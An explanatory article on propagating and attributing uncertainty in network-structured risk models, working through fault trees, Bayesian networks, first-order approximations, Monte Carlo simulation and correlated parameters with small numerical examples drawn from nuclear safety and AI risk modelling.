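# Propagating and attributing uncertainty in network-structured risk models

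## Risk models drawn as networks, and the uncertainty in them

A network-structured risk model breaks a possible harm into factors and draws them as a network. Each point, or node, stands for one uncertain quantity or event, such as how often someone attempts an attack, whether a safety system works, or how much an accident costs. Arrows show which factors depend on which. An analyst computes the overall risk of the harm from the probabilities at the nodes. Nuclear engineers built large models of this kind in the 1970s, other industries took up the approach, and by 2025 researchers were building them for harms from AI systems.

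Analysts rarely know the inputs to a network-structured risk model well. They may estimate an attack rate from a few incidents, and a success probability from the judgement of a handful of experts. Propagation computes how uncertain the result is from the uncertainty in the inputs. Attribution divides the result's uncertainty among the inputs that cause it. Both take more work than producing a point estimate, a single number with no statement of its uncertainty, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how they help a decision-maker.

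### What "risk" means here

The usual starting point is a definition from two American engineering consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. For them a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each thing that can go wrong is a scenario s, with a probability p and a damage x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

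R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1 to N

The nuclear power industry and its US regulator use this definition, according to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI.

A risk curve shows, for every level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. An analyst builds it by ranking the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities from the worst one downward. Kaplan and Garrick prefer the curve to the common formula "probability times consequence", and they write that a single number "is not a big enough concept" for risk. The formula gives the same value to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion and a certain loss of $1 million, though few people would treat the two alike. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, similarly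 argues that the expected loss may serve a decision-maker who cares about averages, but not one who gives extra weight to the extremes.

No list of scenarios is complete, as critics of early reactor studies pointed out. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category called "other" and asking what evidence bears on its probability. Some evidence always exists, because nothing in that category has happened yet; any scenario that had happened would be on the list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this record of non-occurrence into an estimate. This is better than leaving the category out, but the record constrains how often unlisted scenarios occur, not how much damage they would do. For a technology only a few years old, it constrains even their frequency loosely.

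### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees.

A fault tree works backward from one unwanted "top event", such as the loss of a reactor's cooling, to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. Logic gates join these failures. An AND gate requires all of its inputs to fail, so if they are independent, their probabilities multiply. An OR gate requires only one, so the probability is one minus the chance that none of them fails. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each has a 0.01 chance of failing in a given year. The AND gate gives a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 that both fail. If the pumps also share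 a power supply that fails with probability 0.001, the OR gate above them gives 1 − 0.9999 × 0.999, or about 0.0011, nearly all of which comes from the power supply.

An event tree runs forward from an initiating event and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. For example, a pipe might break once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling might then fail one time in 100, and the containment building might then leak one time in ten. Multiplying along the path gives one release in a million years. Analysts often combine event trees with fault trees, which supply the probability at each branch.

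A Bayesian network, formalised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is more general than a fault tree. It is a directed graph without loops in which each node has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the nodes that point to it. If a node and its parents have finitely many states, a conditional probability table lists the probability of each of the node's states for each combination of the parents' states. A fault tree gate is the special case in which every entry is 0 or 1.

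The arithmetic rests on the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Applying it again and again gives the joint probability of any number of factors:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × … × P(xₙ given x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This always holds, but it is of little practical use, since the last term needs a number for every combination of all the other factors. The graph is what shortens it. If the analyst numbers the nodes so that parents come before children, each term needs to mention only the parents:

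P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × … × P(xₙ given its parents)

If we return to the two pumps, leave out the power supply, and add a flood that can disable both, the flood points to each pump and both pumps point to the loss of cooling. With two states per node, the network needs 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 numbers, against 15 for an unrestricted joint distribution over the four nodes. If the flood has probability 0.01, and each pump fails with probability 0.9 in a flood and 0.001 otherwise, each pump still fails about one year in a hundred. But the chance that both fail is now 0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.001², or about 0.0081, some eighty times the figure from the AND gate. Paté-Cornell stresses this kind of external event because it hits every component at once and undoes the redundancy. An analyst who thought of the flood could put it into a fault tree too, but the network has the advantage that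 the flood can make a pump's failure more likely without making it certain.

Jackson and colleagues see two main advantages in using Bayesian networks to model AI risk. The networks can represent a cyberattack whose later stages depend on earlier ones, and analysts can update them as benchmark results, red-team exercises (in which testers play the attacker) and incident reports come in. But the networks can require many probabilities: a two-state node with ten two-state parents has a table of 1,024 rows. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated values.

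### Chance and lack of knowledge

Paté-Cornell uses a die to explain the two basic kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the chance variation that would remain even if every parameter (every number the model needs as input) were known. With a balanced die, for example, each face has a probability of 1/6 and only the result of the next throw is unknown. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. It arises if the die may be loaded, because the probabilities themselves are then in doubt.

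Kaplan and Garrick draw much the same distinction between "frequency", what repeated trials would show, and "probability", a degree of belief. Someone's estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss of a coin is one number, but their estimate of the share of heads in 10,000 tosses is a curve over the possible shares. The number is the average of the curve, but it isn't enough to recover the curve. Someone who has tossed the coin all day and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 0.5, so a point estimate leaves out the difference in what they know about the coin.

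The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The National Research Council's *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000) warns that modelling assumptions can turn natural randomness into a gap in knowledge, and the reverse. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, note that the two often coexist in engineering. Wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical data, so Li and colleagues treat the description of that randomness as epistemic.

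According to guidance on uncertainty from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the structure of a probabilistic risk model already represents aleatory uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty is epistemic, and the NRC divides it into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers, such as an entry in a conditional probability table. Model uncertainty concerns the structure, such as whether an arrow is missing or whether two factors really multiply. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the analyst left out, which is Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category again. Most methods of propagation and attribution deal with parameters and take the structure as given, and errors in the structure are harder to quantify.

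Touzet and colleagues judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic, which means that research could in principle remove much of it. The uncertainty arises because historical data are scarce, outside researchers often lack access to the systems, and developers fit those systems to data instead of designing them part by part. Touzet and colleagues expect much of it to persist for as long as developers build AI in this way.

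### Two small models

The first model has three factors. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, compute risk as the frequency with which someone sets off a chain of events, times the probability that the chain runs to its end, times the harm that results. A bare version of this is

yearly loss = attempts per year × success probability × damage per success

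The three factors are independent, and each is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The uncertainty in each factor is multiplicative, so the factor is as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it. It can never be negative, and it has a long tail of high values. The log standard deviation, s, sets the width of the distribution. Each factor has about a two-thirds chance of lying between its median divided by eˢ and its median times eˢ, where e is about 2.718.

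| Factor | Median | Log standard deviation | Two-thirds range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 0.5 | 61 to 165 |
| Success probability | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.0037 to 0.027 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | 1.2 | $0.6 million to $6.6 million |

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so it can give a probability above 1, which is impossible, but with these numbers the chance of that is about two in a million. Multiplying the medians gives the point estimate, 100 × 0.01 × $2 million = $2 million a year.

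The three distributions describe epistemic uncertainty about long-run figures, and the yearly loss is itself a long-run average. Actual losses also vary by chance from year to year. Even if an analyst knew that there were exactly 100 attempts a year, each with a success probability of exactly 0.01, the number of successes would still vary. It would average one a year, but about 37% of years (0.99 to the power 100) would have none.

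The second model is a Bayesian network with two nodes: whether someone bypasses a system's safeguards, and whether harm follows. The probability of a bypass is 0.2. Harm follows with probability 0.4 if the safeguards are bypassed and 0.025 if they hold. There are two routes to harm, and their probabilities add:

P(harm) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10

The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. Of the 10% chance of harm, 8 percentage points come through a bypass, so an investigator who knows only that harm occurred should raise the probability of a bypass from 20% to 80%. These calculations treat the three parameters as exact. If the true probability of a bypass were 0.4, the chance of harm would be 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.025 = 17.5%.

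### How much of the uncertainty to work out

Not every decision needs a full uncertainty analysis. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, set out six levels of analysis, numbered 0 to 5, and Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, matched them to the methods engineers use.

At level 0 the analyst only identifies the hazard. That can be enough where the policy is to tolerate no risk, or where the remedy is cheap and the choice obvious. Level 1 is a worst-case analysis, which combines pessimistic assumptions to find the greatest possible loss. Abrahamsson finds it of little practical value, since someone can always imagine a less likely event that would make the loss greater. The three-factor model has no worst case, because a lognormal quantity has no maximum.

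Level 2 replaces the worst case with "plausible upper bounds". Many engineering disciplines work this way; fire engineers, for instance, test a public building against a set of severe but credible fires. For the three-factor model, an analyst might set each factor to the value it has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding. Those values are about 228 attempts, a success probability of 0.052 and $14.4 million of damage, and their product is roughly $170 million a year. The chance of a loss above that figure is far smaller than one in twenty, since it would take high values of several factors together or an extreme value of one. How cautious the estimate is depends on how many factors the model multiplies, so two options assessed this way may not be comparable. Paté-Cornell objects that upper bounds do not necessarily rank risks in the same order as their means do.

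Level 3 is the best estimate, here $2 million. It is common in cost-benefit analysis and offsets the pessimism of upper bounds. However, a decision-maker who has both figures still does not know how the probability is spread between $2 million and $170 million, or beyond.

Level 4 gives that spread as a single distribution of outcomes that mixes chance with lack of knowledge. Analysts usually obtain it by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation for many random sets of inputs. Level 5 separates the two and produces a family of risk curves, the form that Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk also takes. In the three-factor model, each plausible set of factor values gives one curve, which shows how losses would vary by chance from year to year. A reader can pick a level of damage, read its frequency off the 90% curve, and be 90% confident that damage of that size or worse occurs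 no more often than that.

Paté-Cornell concedes that such an analysis can be complex and costly, and that people have long made sound decisions about risk without one. Abrahamsson considers the single distribution of level 4 enough for anyone who wants only a full account of the uncertainty. The separation at level 5 helps those who want to reduce the uncertainty, because further study can bring the curves closer together but cannot remove the chance variation each curve describes.

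## Carrying uncertainty from the inputs to the result

Propagation starts from a model and a probability distribution for each of its inputs. The methods below are ordered from most restrictive to most general. An exact formula gives the whole distribution of the result but exists for few models, while Monte Carlo simulation works for almost any model with some random error. The inputs here are independent; correlation between them changes the results and needs separate treatment.

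### Exact formulas

The three-factor model has an exact solution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and adding independent bell curves gives another bell curve, whose variance is the sum of the separate variances. The log variance of the yearly loss is therefore

0.5² + 1.0² + 1.2² = 0.25 + 1.00 + 1.44 = 2.69

and its log standard deviation is √2.69, or about 1.64. So the yearly loss is itself lognormal, with a median of $2 million, the same as the point estimate.

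The other figures follow from the standard formulas for a lognormal distribution. The 95th percentile is the median multiplied by e to the power 1.645 × 1.64, which is about 14.8, and the 5th percentile is the median divided by the same number, so the range is roughly $0.13 million to $30 million. The mean is the median times e to the power 2.69/2, or about $7.7 million. It is nearly four times the point estimate because the long tail of high values pulls the average up, and the loss has about a one-in-five chance of exceeding the mean. The standard deviation is about $28 million.

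Using the mean loss of $7.7 million instead of the point estimate of $2 million can change a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and prevents the whole loss. A decision-maker who cares about average costs would reject it based on the point estimate but buy it based on the mean.

Small changes to the model can rule out an exact solution. If the analyst adds a second route to the same damage, the total loss becomes a sum of two lognormal quantities, which is not lognormal and whose distribution has no simple formula. Capping the success probability at 1 also rules out the exact solution. According to *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), analytical methods are ideal because they introduce no approximation, but they work only in simple cases.

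### First-order approximation

The usual shortcut replaces the model with a straight line, or its equivalent in several dimensions, that touches it at the best estimates of the inputs. The analyst works out how much the result changes per unit change in each input, multiplies by that input's standard deviation, and adds up the squares:

variance of result ≈ sum over inputs of (slope × standard deviation of input)²

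The method needs only a mean and standard deviation for each input, and it returns only a mean and standard deviation for the result. To get a range, the analyst has to assume a shape for the result's distribution, usually a bell curve. Measurement laboratories have long worked this way, and OIML's guide sets out when the method is valid.

In the three-factor model, the slopes are easiest to find in logarithms. The yearly loss is $2 million × eᵈ, where d is the total deviation of the three logarithms from their medians and has a standard deviation of 1.64. Near d = 0, eᵈ is close to 1 + d. The approximation uses 1 + d for all values of d, which gives the loss a standard deviation of $2 million × 1.64, or about $3.3 million. The true standard deviation is near $28 million.

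The error comes from values far from the median. When d is two standard deviations above zero, the straight line gives a loss of $8.6 million, while the model gives $53 million. When d is two standard deviations below zero, the line gives an impossible loss of minus $4.6 million, while the model gives $75,000. High losses contribute most of the true standard deviation, and the straight line underestimates them.

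An analyst can do better by drawing the line at the means of the three factors and using their actual standard deviations. This gives the right mean, but a standard deviation of only $17.5 million. The squared ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.28 for attempts, 1.72 for success and 3.22 for damage. The approximation adds these to get 5.22 for the product, but the exact figure for independent factors is 1.28 × 2.72 × 4.22 − 1, or about 13.7. The approximation omits the terms that multiply two or three of these squared ratios together, which account for cases where several factors are far from their means at once.

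| Method | Mean ($ million) | Standard deviation ($ million) | 5th to 95th percentile ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 7.7 | 28 | 0.13 to 30 |
| First-order, at the medians in logarithms | 2.0 | 3.3 | −3.4 to 7.4 |
| First-order, at the means | 7.7 | 17.5 | −21 to 37 |

The ranges for the two approximations assume a bell curve. A reader of the middle row would infer a 5% chance of a loss above $7.4 million, but the actual chance is about 21%.

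OIML's conditions for a non-linear model include that the omitted terms be negligible, which in practice requires narrow input distributions. If the three log standard deviations were a tenth as large, the approximation at the medians would give a standard deviation of $328,000, and the exact formula would give $335,000. Adding terms for curvature makes the approximation usable for somewhat wider inputs. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which wrote the guide that OIML reproduces, has drafted an amendment on this point. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025) requires higher-order terms in the estimate itself when non-linearity is significant, because the mean of a non-linear function generally differs from the function at the mean inputs. For the three-factor model, the next term raises the estimated mean from $2 million to $4.7 million, still well below the exact mean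 of $7.7 million. JCGM acknowledges that the correction is complete only when the terms beyond the second order are negligible.

### Networks with uncertain probability tables

In the safeguard example, let a, b and c stand for the probabilities of a bypass, of harm after a bypass, and of harm when the safeguards hold. Then

P(harm) = a × b + (1 − a) × c

When b is 0.4 and c is 0.025, this becomes 0.025 + 0.375a, which is linear in a. It is also linear in b or in c when the other two are fixed.

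The same is true of every discrete Bayesian network, as Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2013) explain in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*. The probability of an outcome is a sum over all the combinations of states that include it, and each term multiplies one table entry per node, so a given entry x appears at most once in a term. The sum therefore has the form αx + β, where α and β do not depend on x. If x changes, the other entries in its row have to change too, because the row must add up to 1. Kjærulff and van der Gaag scale those entries in proportion, which keeps them linear in x as well. With several uncertain entries, the formula contains products of different entries but no squares.

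For independent quantities, the mean of a product is the product of the means. An analyst can therefore find the mean probability of an outcome by replacing every entry in the network with its mean and calculating as usual. The entries within one row depend on each other, but this doesn't affect the result because two entries from the same row never appear in the same term. Nakamura, Nishino and Yasuda (2026) obtain the same equality in *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach*.

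The three-factor model is also linear in each factor. The means of its factors are about 113 attempts, a success probability of 0.0165 and $4.1 million of damage, and their product is $7.7 million. The point estimate of $2 million was too low because it multiplied medians. Multiplying the most likely values would be worse, giving only about $136,000 for these three distributions. The difference matters wherever experts supply a "best guess" without saying whether it is a mean, a median or a most likely value. Murray and colleagues ask for a most likely value and a confidence interval, then fit distributions and simulate, so they do not depend on multiplying the guesses.

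Linearity also bears on a dispute that Kjærulff and van der Gaag describe. Experiments published in 1996 randomly varied the parameters of medical networks and averaged the probability that the network gave to the true diagnosis. The results led to the suggestion that Bayesian networks are insensitive to inaccurate parameters. Kjærulff and van der Gaag object that inaccuracies show up in the variation of these probabilities, not in their average. Linearity supports their objection when the network is given no evidence, because independent errors that average zero then leave the mean probability of an outcome unchanged, however large they are. The argument holds only roughly for a diagnosis, which is conditional on symptoms.

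### The spread around the mean

A second-order Bayesian network puts a probability distribution on each row of its tables. For a node with two states, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1. An analyst who starts by treating all values as equally likely, then sees the event happen in n cases and not happen in m, ends with Beta(n + 1, m + 1). The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to nodes with more states. If the distribution's parameters sum to S, a probability with mean μ has variance μ(1 − μ)/(S + 1). In *Second-Order Learning and Inference using Incomplete Data for Uncertain Bayesian Networks*, Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues use this formula for two-node networks like the safeguard example.

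Suppose that separate records show one bypass in eight attempts, three cases of harm in eight bypasses, and no harm in 38 cases where the safeguards held. The distributions are then

- Beta(2, 8) for a, with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.12
- Beta(4, 6) for b, with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.15
- Beta(1, 39) for c, with mean 0.025 and standard deviation 0.024.

The mean probability of harm is still 10%. To find the variance, the analyst treats the two routes to harm separately. For the product of two independent quantities,

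var(ab) = var(a) × var(b) + var(a) × (mean of b)² + (mean of a)² × var(b)

The route through a bypass has a variance of 35.2 squared percentage points, and the other route has 4.0. Both routes depend on the parameter a, but a higher a makes one more likely and the other less likely, which reduces the total variance by 2.9. The total is about 36, so the standard deviation is 6.0 percentage points. If the distributions had the same averages but ten times the S, the mean would still be 10% and the standard deviation would be 1.9 percentage points.

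For a bet on one event, the mean probability of 10% is enough. The spread matters when the same uncertain parameters apply more than once. If two systems use the same safeguards, and their outcomes are independent given those parameters, the probability of harm in both is the mean of the squared probability. With a standard deviation of 0.06, that is 0.10² + 0.06² = 1.36%, compared with 1% from squaring the mean.

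Nakamura and colleagues automate this calculation for larger networks. Their method turns the network into a circuit of additions and multiplications and carries variances and covariances through it. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the network if the network's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree, stays below a fixed limit. They tested the method on all 70 networks with two-state nodes in a public collection, the largest with 122 nodes. Once the circuit was built, finding a variance took at most 0.025 seconds, and the slowest network took about 10 seconds from start to finish.

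One of their examples is a network about algal activity. With assumed variances for the table entries, the probability that chlorophyll is in one of its two states has a mean of 0.528 and a standard deviation of 0.062. A threshold of 0.55 is only about a third of a standard deviation above that mean, so the mean alone is a weak basis for a decision that depends on whether the probability is below 0.55.

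Uncertainty does not necessarily grow as a network gets deeper. Neapolitan and Kenevan (2013) prove in *Investigation of Variances in Belief Networks* that when the probabilities have Beta distributions, the variance of a node's probability before any evidence is no greater than the largest variance in that node's table. They take this as reassurance that if we are confident in the entries, we can be confident in the results. The safeguard example is consistent with their bound, since the standard deviation for harm is 0.06 and the largest in its table is 0.15.

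The bound is less reassuring for rare harms because it limits absolute variance. For example, if an attack needs five steps in a row, each with an independent Beta(2, 8) success probability, the chance that all five succeed has a mean of 0.00032 and a standard deviation of about 0.0006. This standard deviation is far inside the bound, but it is 190% of the mean, compared with 60% for a single step. The bound is therefore little help to a decision-maker who wants to know whether a catastrophe is a one-in-1,000 or a one-in-100,000 event.

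Where exact variances take too much computation, analysts again use the first-order approximation, here called the "delta method". In the safeguard example it gives 5.7 percentage points instead of 6.0, a much smaller error than in the three-factor model, because the terms it drops are small here. Rohmer (2020), in *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, traces the approach from a 1996 simulation method that needed many random samples to a 2008 version that replaced the sampling with the delta method. One fast variant passes means and variances from node to node, but *Uncertain Bayesian Networks* (2022) notes that it is exact only for polytrees, which are networks with no loops even when arrow directions are ignored. *SOLBP* (2022) applies the delta method to message passing in networks that do have loops. Rohmer also warns that choosing a Beta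 or Dirichlet distribution is itself an assumption, which can influence the result and suggest more knowledge than exists. Some analysts use intervals for this reason.

The equality between the mean result and the result at the mean inputs breaks down for conditional queries. The probability that a bypass occurred, given that harm occurred, is

P(bypass given harm) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)c)

Here the parameters appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so the query is a ratio of two linear functions. If a stays at 0.2 and b at 0.4, and c is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.045, the mean of c is still 0.025, which gives a result of 80%. But the two possible values of c give 95% and 69%, which average 82%.

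The spread of a ratio is also harder to find, and Nakamura and colleagues can only approximate it, again with a first-order expansion. With the three Beta distributions above, the approximation gives a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points around the mean of 80%. One standard deviation above the mean would be 101%, so a bell curve is the wrong shape for this query.

### Monte Carlo simulation

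Monte Carlo simulation needs a way to draw random values of the inputs and a way to run the model, but no formula for the result's distribution and no slopes. *Propagating Uncertainty in Bayesian Networks by Probabilistic Logic Sampling* (Henrion, 1986) introduced probabilistic logic sampling, which applies this idea to chance events in a Bayesian network. The method goes through the nodes, parents before children, and draws each node's state from the row of its table that matches the states already drawn for its parents. In the safeguard example, it first draws whether a bypass happens, with probability 0.2, and then whether harm follows, with probability 0.4 or 0.025 depending on the first draw. Henrion developed the method for large networks with many connections, where the exact algorithms of the time could take exponentially long.

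Logic sampling on its own treats the table entries as exact. To include uncertainty about them, an analyst puts it inside a second loop:

1. Choose the number of outer draws, M, and the number of inner runs, N.
2. Draw a value for every uncertain parameter from its distribution.
3. Keeping these values, simulate the chance events N times, parents before children.
4. Record a result for this set of parameters, such as the share of runs that ended in harm.
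5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are M results.
6. Sort the results. Their average estimates the mean, and the value with 5% of the results below it estimates the 5th percentile.

The outer loop represents epistemic uncertainty and the inner loop represents chance. Keeping the two separate produces the family of risk curves in Paté-Cornell's level 5, with one curve for each outer draw. It also requires many more simulations, since 10,000 outer draws with 1,000 inner runs each add up to ten million. An analyst who wants only the single mixed distribution of level 4 can do one inner run per outer draw (N = 1) and record each outcome.

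Too few inner runs make the epistemic spread look wider than it is, because chance variation adds to it. In the safeguard example, the true standard deviation of the probability of harm is 6.0 percentage points. The shares recorded in step 4 have a standard deviation of 6.7 points when N is 100 and 6.1 points when N is 1,000. The problem disappears if a formula can replace the inner loop. This is possible in both running examples, so the analyst only has to draw parameters and apply the formula.

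Any simulation result has a sampling error. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the result divided by √M, where M is the number of draws. For the three-factor model with 10,000 draws, this is $28 million / 100, or $0.28 million, on a mean of $7.7 million. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and reducing it to 1% of the mean takes about 137,000 draws. The method suits large models because the number of inputs does not appear in the formula.

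Some summaries take more draws to estimate precisely than others. With the same 10,000 draws, the standard error is about $0.04 million on the median and $1.0 million on the 95th percentile. The standard deviation is much harder to estimate because it depends on a few very large losses. Most runs of 10,000 draws give a figure below the true $28 million, and an occasional run gives one far above it. An analyst who estimates the sampling error from the draws will therefore tend to understate it.

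Latin hypercube sampling reduces the sampling error by spreading the draws more evenly. For 10,000 draws, the analyst divides each factor's distribution into 10,000 slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and pairs the values of the different factors at random. With many draws, this removes the part of the error that comes from each factor acting alone. In the three-factor model, that part is 38% of the variance, so the standard error of the mean falls from $0.28 million to about $0.22 million. The rest comes from factors being high or low together, which slicing each factor separately does not control. The gain would be larger in a model that adds its factors.

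OIML's conditions for simulation are looser than its conditions for the first-order method. The model must be continuous near the best estimates but does not have to be differentiable, and the mean and variance of the result must exist. If an analyst gave damage a distribution with tails so heavy that it has no finite mean, the simulated average would never settle, however many draws the computer made, although percentiles would still be available.

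### Updating on evidence

In the safeguard example, simple arithmetic is enough to update the probability of a bypass after harm is observed. For larger networks, a standard exact method groups the nodes into overlapping clusters, arranges the clusters in a tree, and passes information inward to one cluster and then back out. The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest cluster. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every network.

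Analysts can switch to simulation when the clusters grow too large, but evidence makes it less efficient. Logic sampling discards every run that doesn't match the observation. If harm has a probability of 10%, about 1,000 of 10,000 runs are usable, and the estimated probability of a bypass has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If harm has a probability of one in 100,000, there will most likely be no usable runs. This is a serious limitation because rare harms are what risk analysts most often want to explain.

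Shachter and Peot (2013), in *Simulation Approaches to General Probabilistic Inference on Belief Networks*, fix the observed node at its observed value and weight each run by the probability of that observation given its parents. This is usually called likelihood weighting. In the safeguard example, about 2,000 of 10,000 runs include a bypass and have a weight of 0.4, and the other 8,000 have a weight of 0.025. The weights total 800 and 200, which gives the correct 80% probability of a bypass given the observation. Every run contributes to the estimate, and the standard error falls to 0.4 percentage points.

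Their tests, from around 1990, show the same pattern. On a small cancer-diagnosis network without evidence, logic sampling and likelihood weighting had almost equal errors after 250 runs, 0.058 and 0.056 on a scaled measure. With evidence that a patient had severe headaches but no coma, the error was 0.094 for logic sampling and 0.049 for likelihood weighting. After 1,000 runs, these errors fell to 0.042 and 0.018. Shachter and Peot point out that likelihood weighting does badly when a few runs have far larger weights than the rest, because the answer then depends mostly on those runs.

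Another family of methods starts from one complete set of states and repeatedly redraws the state of a single node given its neighbours. Chin and Cooper (2013), in *Stochastic Simulation of Bayesian Belief Networks*, found that Pearl's version can be very slow in certain networks. Probabilities near zero cause trouble, and strict logical rules can stop the method from ever reaching the right answer. In Shachter and Peot's network with AND and OR nodes and no evidence, Pearl's method had an error of 0.43 after 1,000 runs, compared with 0.03 for logic sampling. Fault trees consist of such nodes, so analysts who convert them to Bayesian networks should be careful with these methods.

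When the parameters are uncertain, an observation changes beliefs about them as well as about the case at hand, which explains the gap between 80% and 82% in the earlier conditional query. Harm is more likely if c is 0.045 than if it is 0.005, so observing harm raises the probability of the higher value from 50% to 58%. With these updated weights, the average of 95% and 69% is 80% again. The 82% uses the original equal weights, so it is the right average only before learning from the incident.

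A single case shifts the parameters more when the analyst knew less beforehand. Neapolitan and Kenevan ignore the shift, arguing that a single case carries no more information than one additional trial. This is reasonable for well-studied parameters. Observing a bypass moves the mean of a Beta(20, 80) distribution from 0.20 to 0.21, but it moves the mean of the Beta(2, 8) distribution in the safeguard example from 0.20 to 0.27.

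Often the observation is incomplete. Suppose the analyst learns that harm occurred but not whether there was a bypass. There is an 80% chance that the incident involved a bypass, so the mean of a rises from 0.20 to about 0.25. The means of b and c rise too, and the three parameters are no longer independent, because if there was no bypass, c is probably higher than the analyst thought. Kaplan and colleagues show how to calculate the resulting covariances exactly for two nodes, but the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of variables, so they recommend an approximation for larger networks.

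Once the parameters are dependent, the mean result also no longer equals the result at the mean inputs. After the incident, the updated means of a, b and c give a 13.5% probability that the next case ends in harm, whereas the correct figure is 13.6%. The difference is small after one incident in a two-node network, but stronger dependence can have much larger effects.

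## What happens when the factors are not independent

The inputs to a risk model often depend on each other, and analysts tend to confuse two kinds of dependence. Events can share a cause, as when a flood disables both pumps. Parameters can share an unknown value, as when an analyst estimates the failure rates of both pumps from the same records. This second kind of dependence reflects what the analyst knows rather than how the pumps behave. Both kinds make joint failure more likely than the product of the individual failure probabilities, but they need different corrections.

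### Shared causes and shared unknowns

Suppose an AI developer relies on two safeguards, and harm requires both to fail. They are filters of the same design, so they have the same failure probability, X, but nobody knows what it is. The analyst gives X a lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.01 and a log standard deviation of 1. If the analyst treats the two filters as separate unknowns, the mean chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But there is only one unknown, so the chance that both fail is X². For a lognormal quantity, the mean of the square is the square of the mean times e to the power s²:

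0.01² × e¹ ≈ 0.00027, or 2.7 in 10,000

The increase comes from the possibility that the design is worse than expected. If X is 0.05, both filters fail 25 times in 10,000, and low values of X cannot offset this because they reduce the chance by at most 1 in 10,000. The 95th percentile also rises, from 3.8 to 9.9 in 10,000. With three identical filters, the mean chance that all fail is about 20 times the product of their individual means.

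Apostolakis and Kaplan described this effect in 1981, and nuclear engineers call it the state-of-knowledge correlation. The NRC illustrates it with their data for two valves, either of which is enough to keep a system working. Treating the valves as independent understates the mean probability of system failure by a factor of 2.7 and the variance by a factor of about 50. To correct this in a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst groups the components whose failure rates come from the same data, draws one failure rate per group in each run, and uses it for every component in the group.

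For the same reason, when two tables in a Bayesian network share an unknown entry, setting every entry to its mean no longer gives the mean probability of an outcome, because the formula for that probability can then contain the square of the shared entry.

Only one of the two kinds of dependence would remain if the analyst knew every parameter exactly. The filters would then fail independently, but the flood would still disable both pumps. Testing the filters therefore reduces the state-of-knowledge correlation, whereas better data on floods would not make the pumps independent. The strength of the dependence can also differ greatly. Learning that one pump has failed raises the probability that the other has failed from 1% to 81%, while for the filters the probability rises from 1% to 2.7%.

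According to the NRC, accounting for one kind of dependence does not account for the other, so a model should include both. Suppose one in ten of each filter's failures comes from an attack that defeats both. If X were known to be 0.01, the chance that both fail would be 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009², or 10.8 in 10,000. Uncertainty about X raises this only to 12.2 in 10,000.

EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, found a similar pattern in nuclear plants. In several plant models it surveyed, the state-of-knowledge correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%, and common causes often contributed more. But the correlation can matter a lot for accidents in which several valves rupture together. For parameters whose 95th percentile is up to five times their median, which is about the width of the distribution for X, EPRI's rule of thumb is that the correction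 stays below 10% if combinations of two correlated failures make up less than about 8% of the total risk. For combinations of three, the limit is about 1%.

Nuclear plant models often meet these limits because they spread the risk over many combinations of failures, few of which involve correlated parameters. An AI risk model in which every route to harm passes through the same two filters would not meet them. The small corrections found in plant models are therefore weak evidence that AI risk modelers can ignore correlations between parameters.

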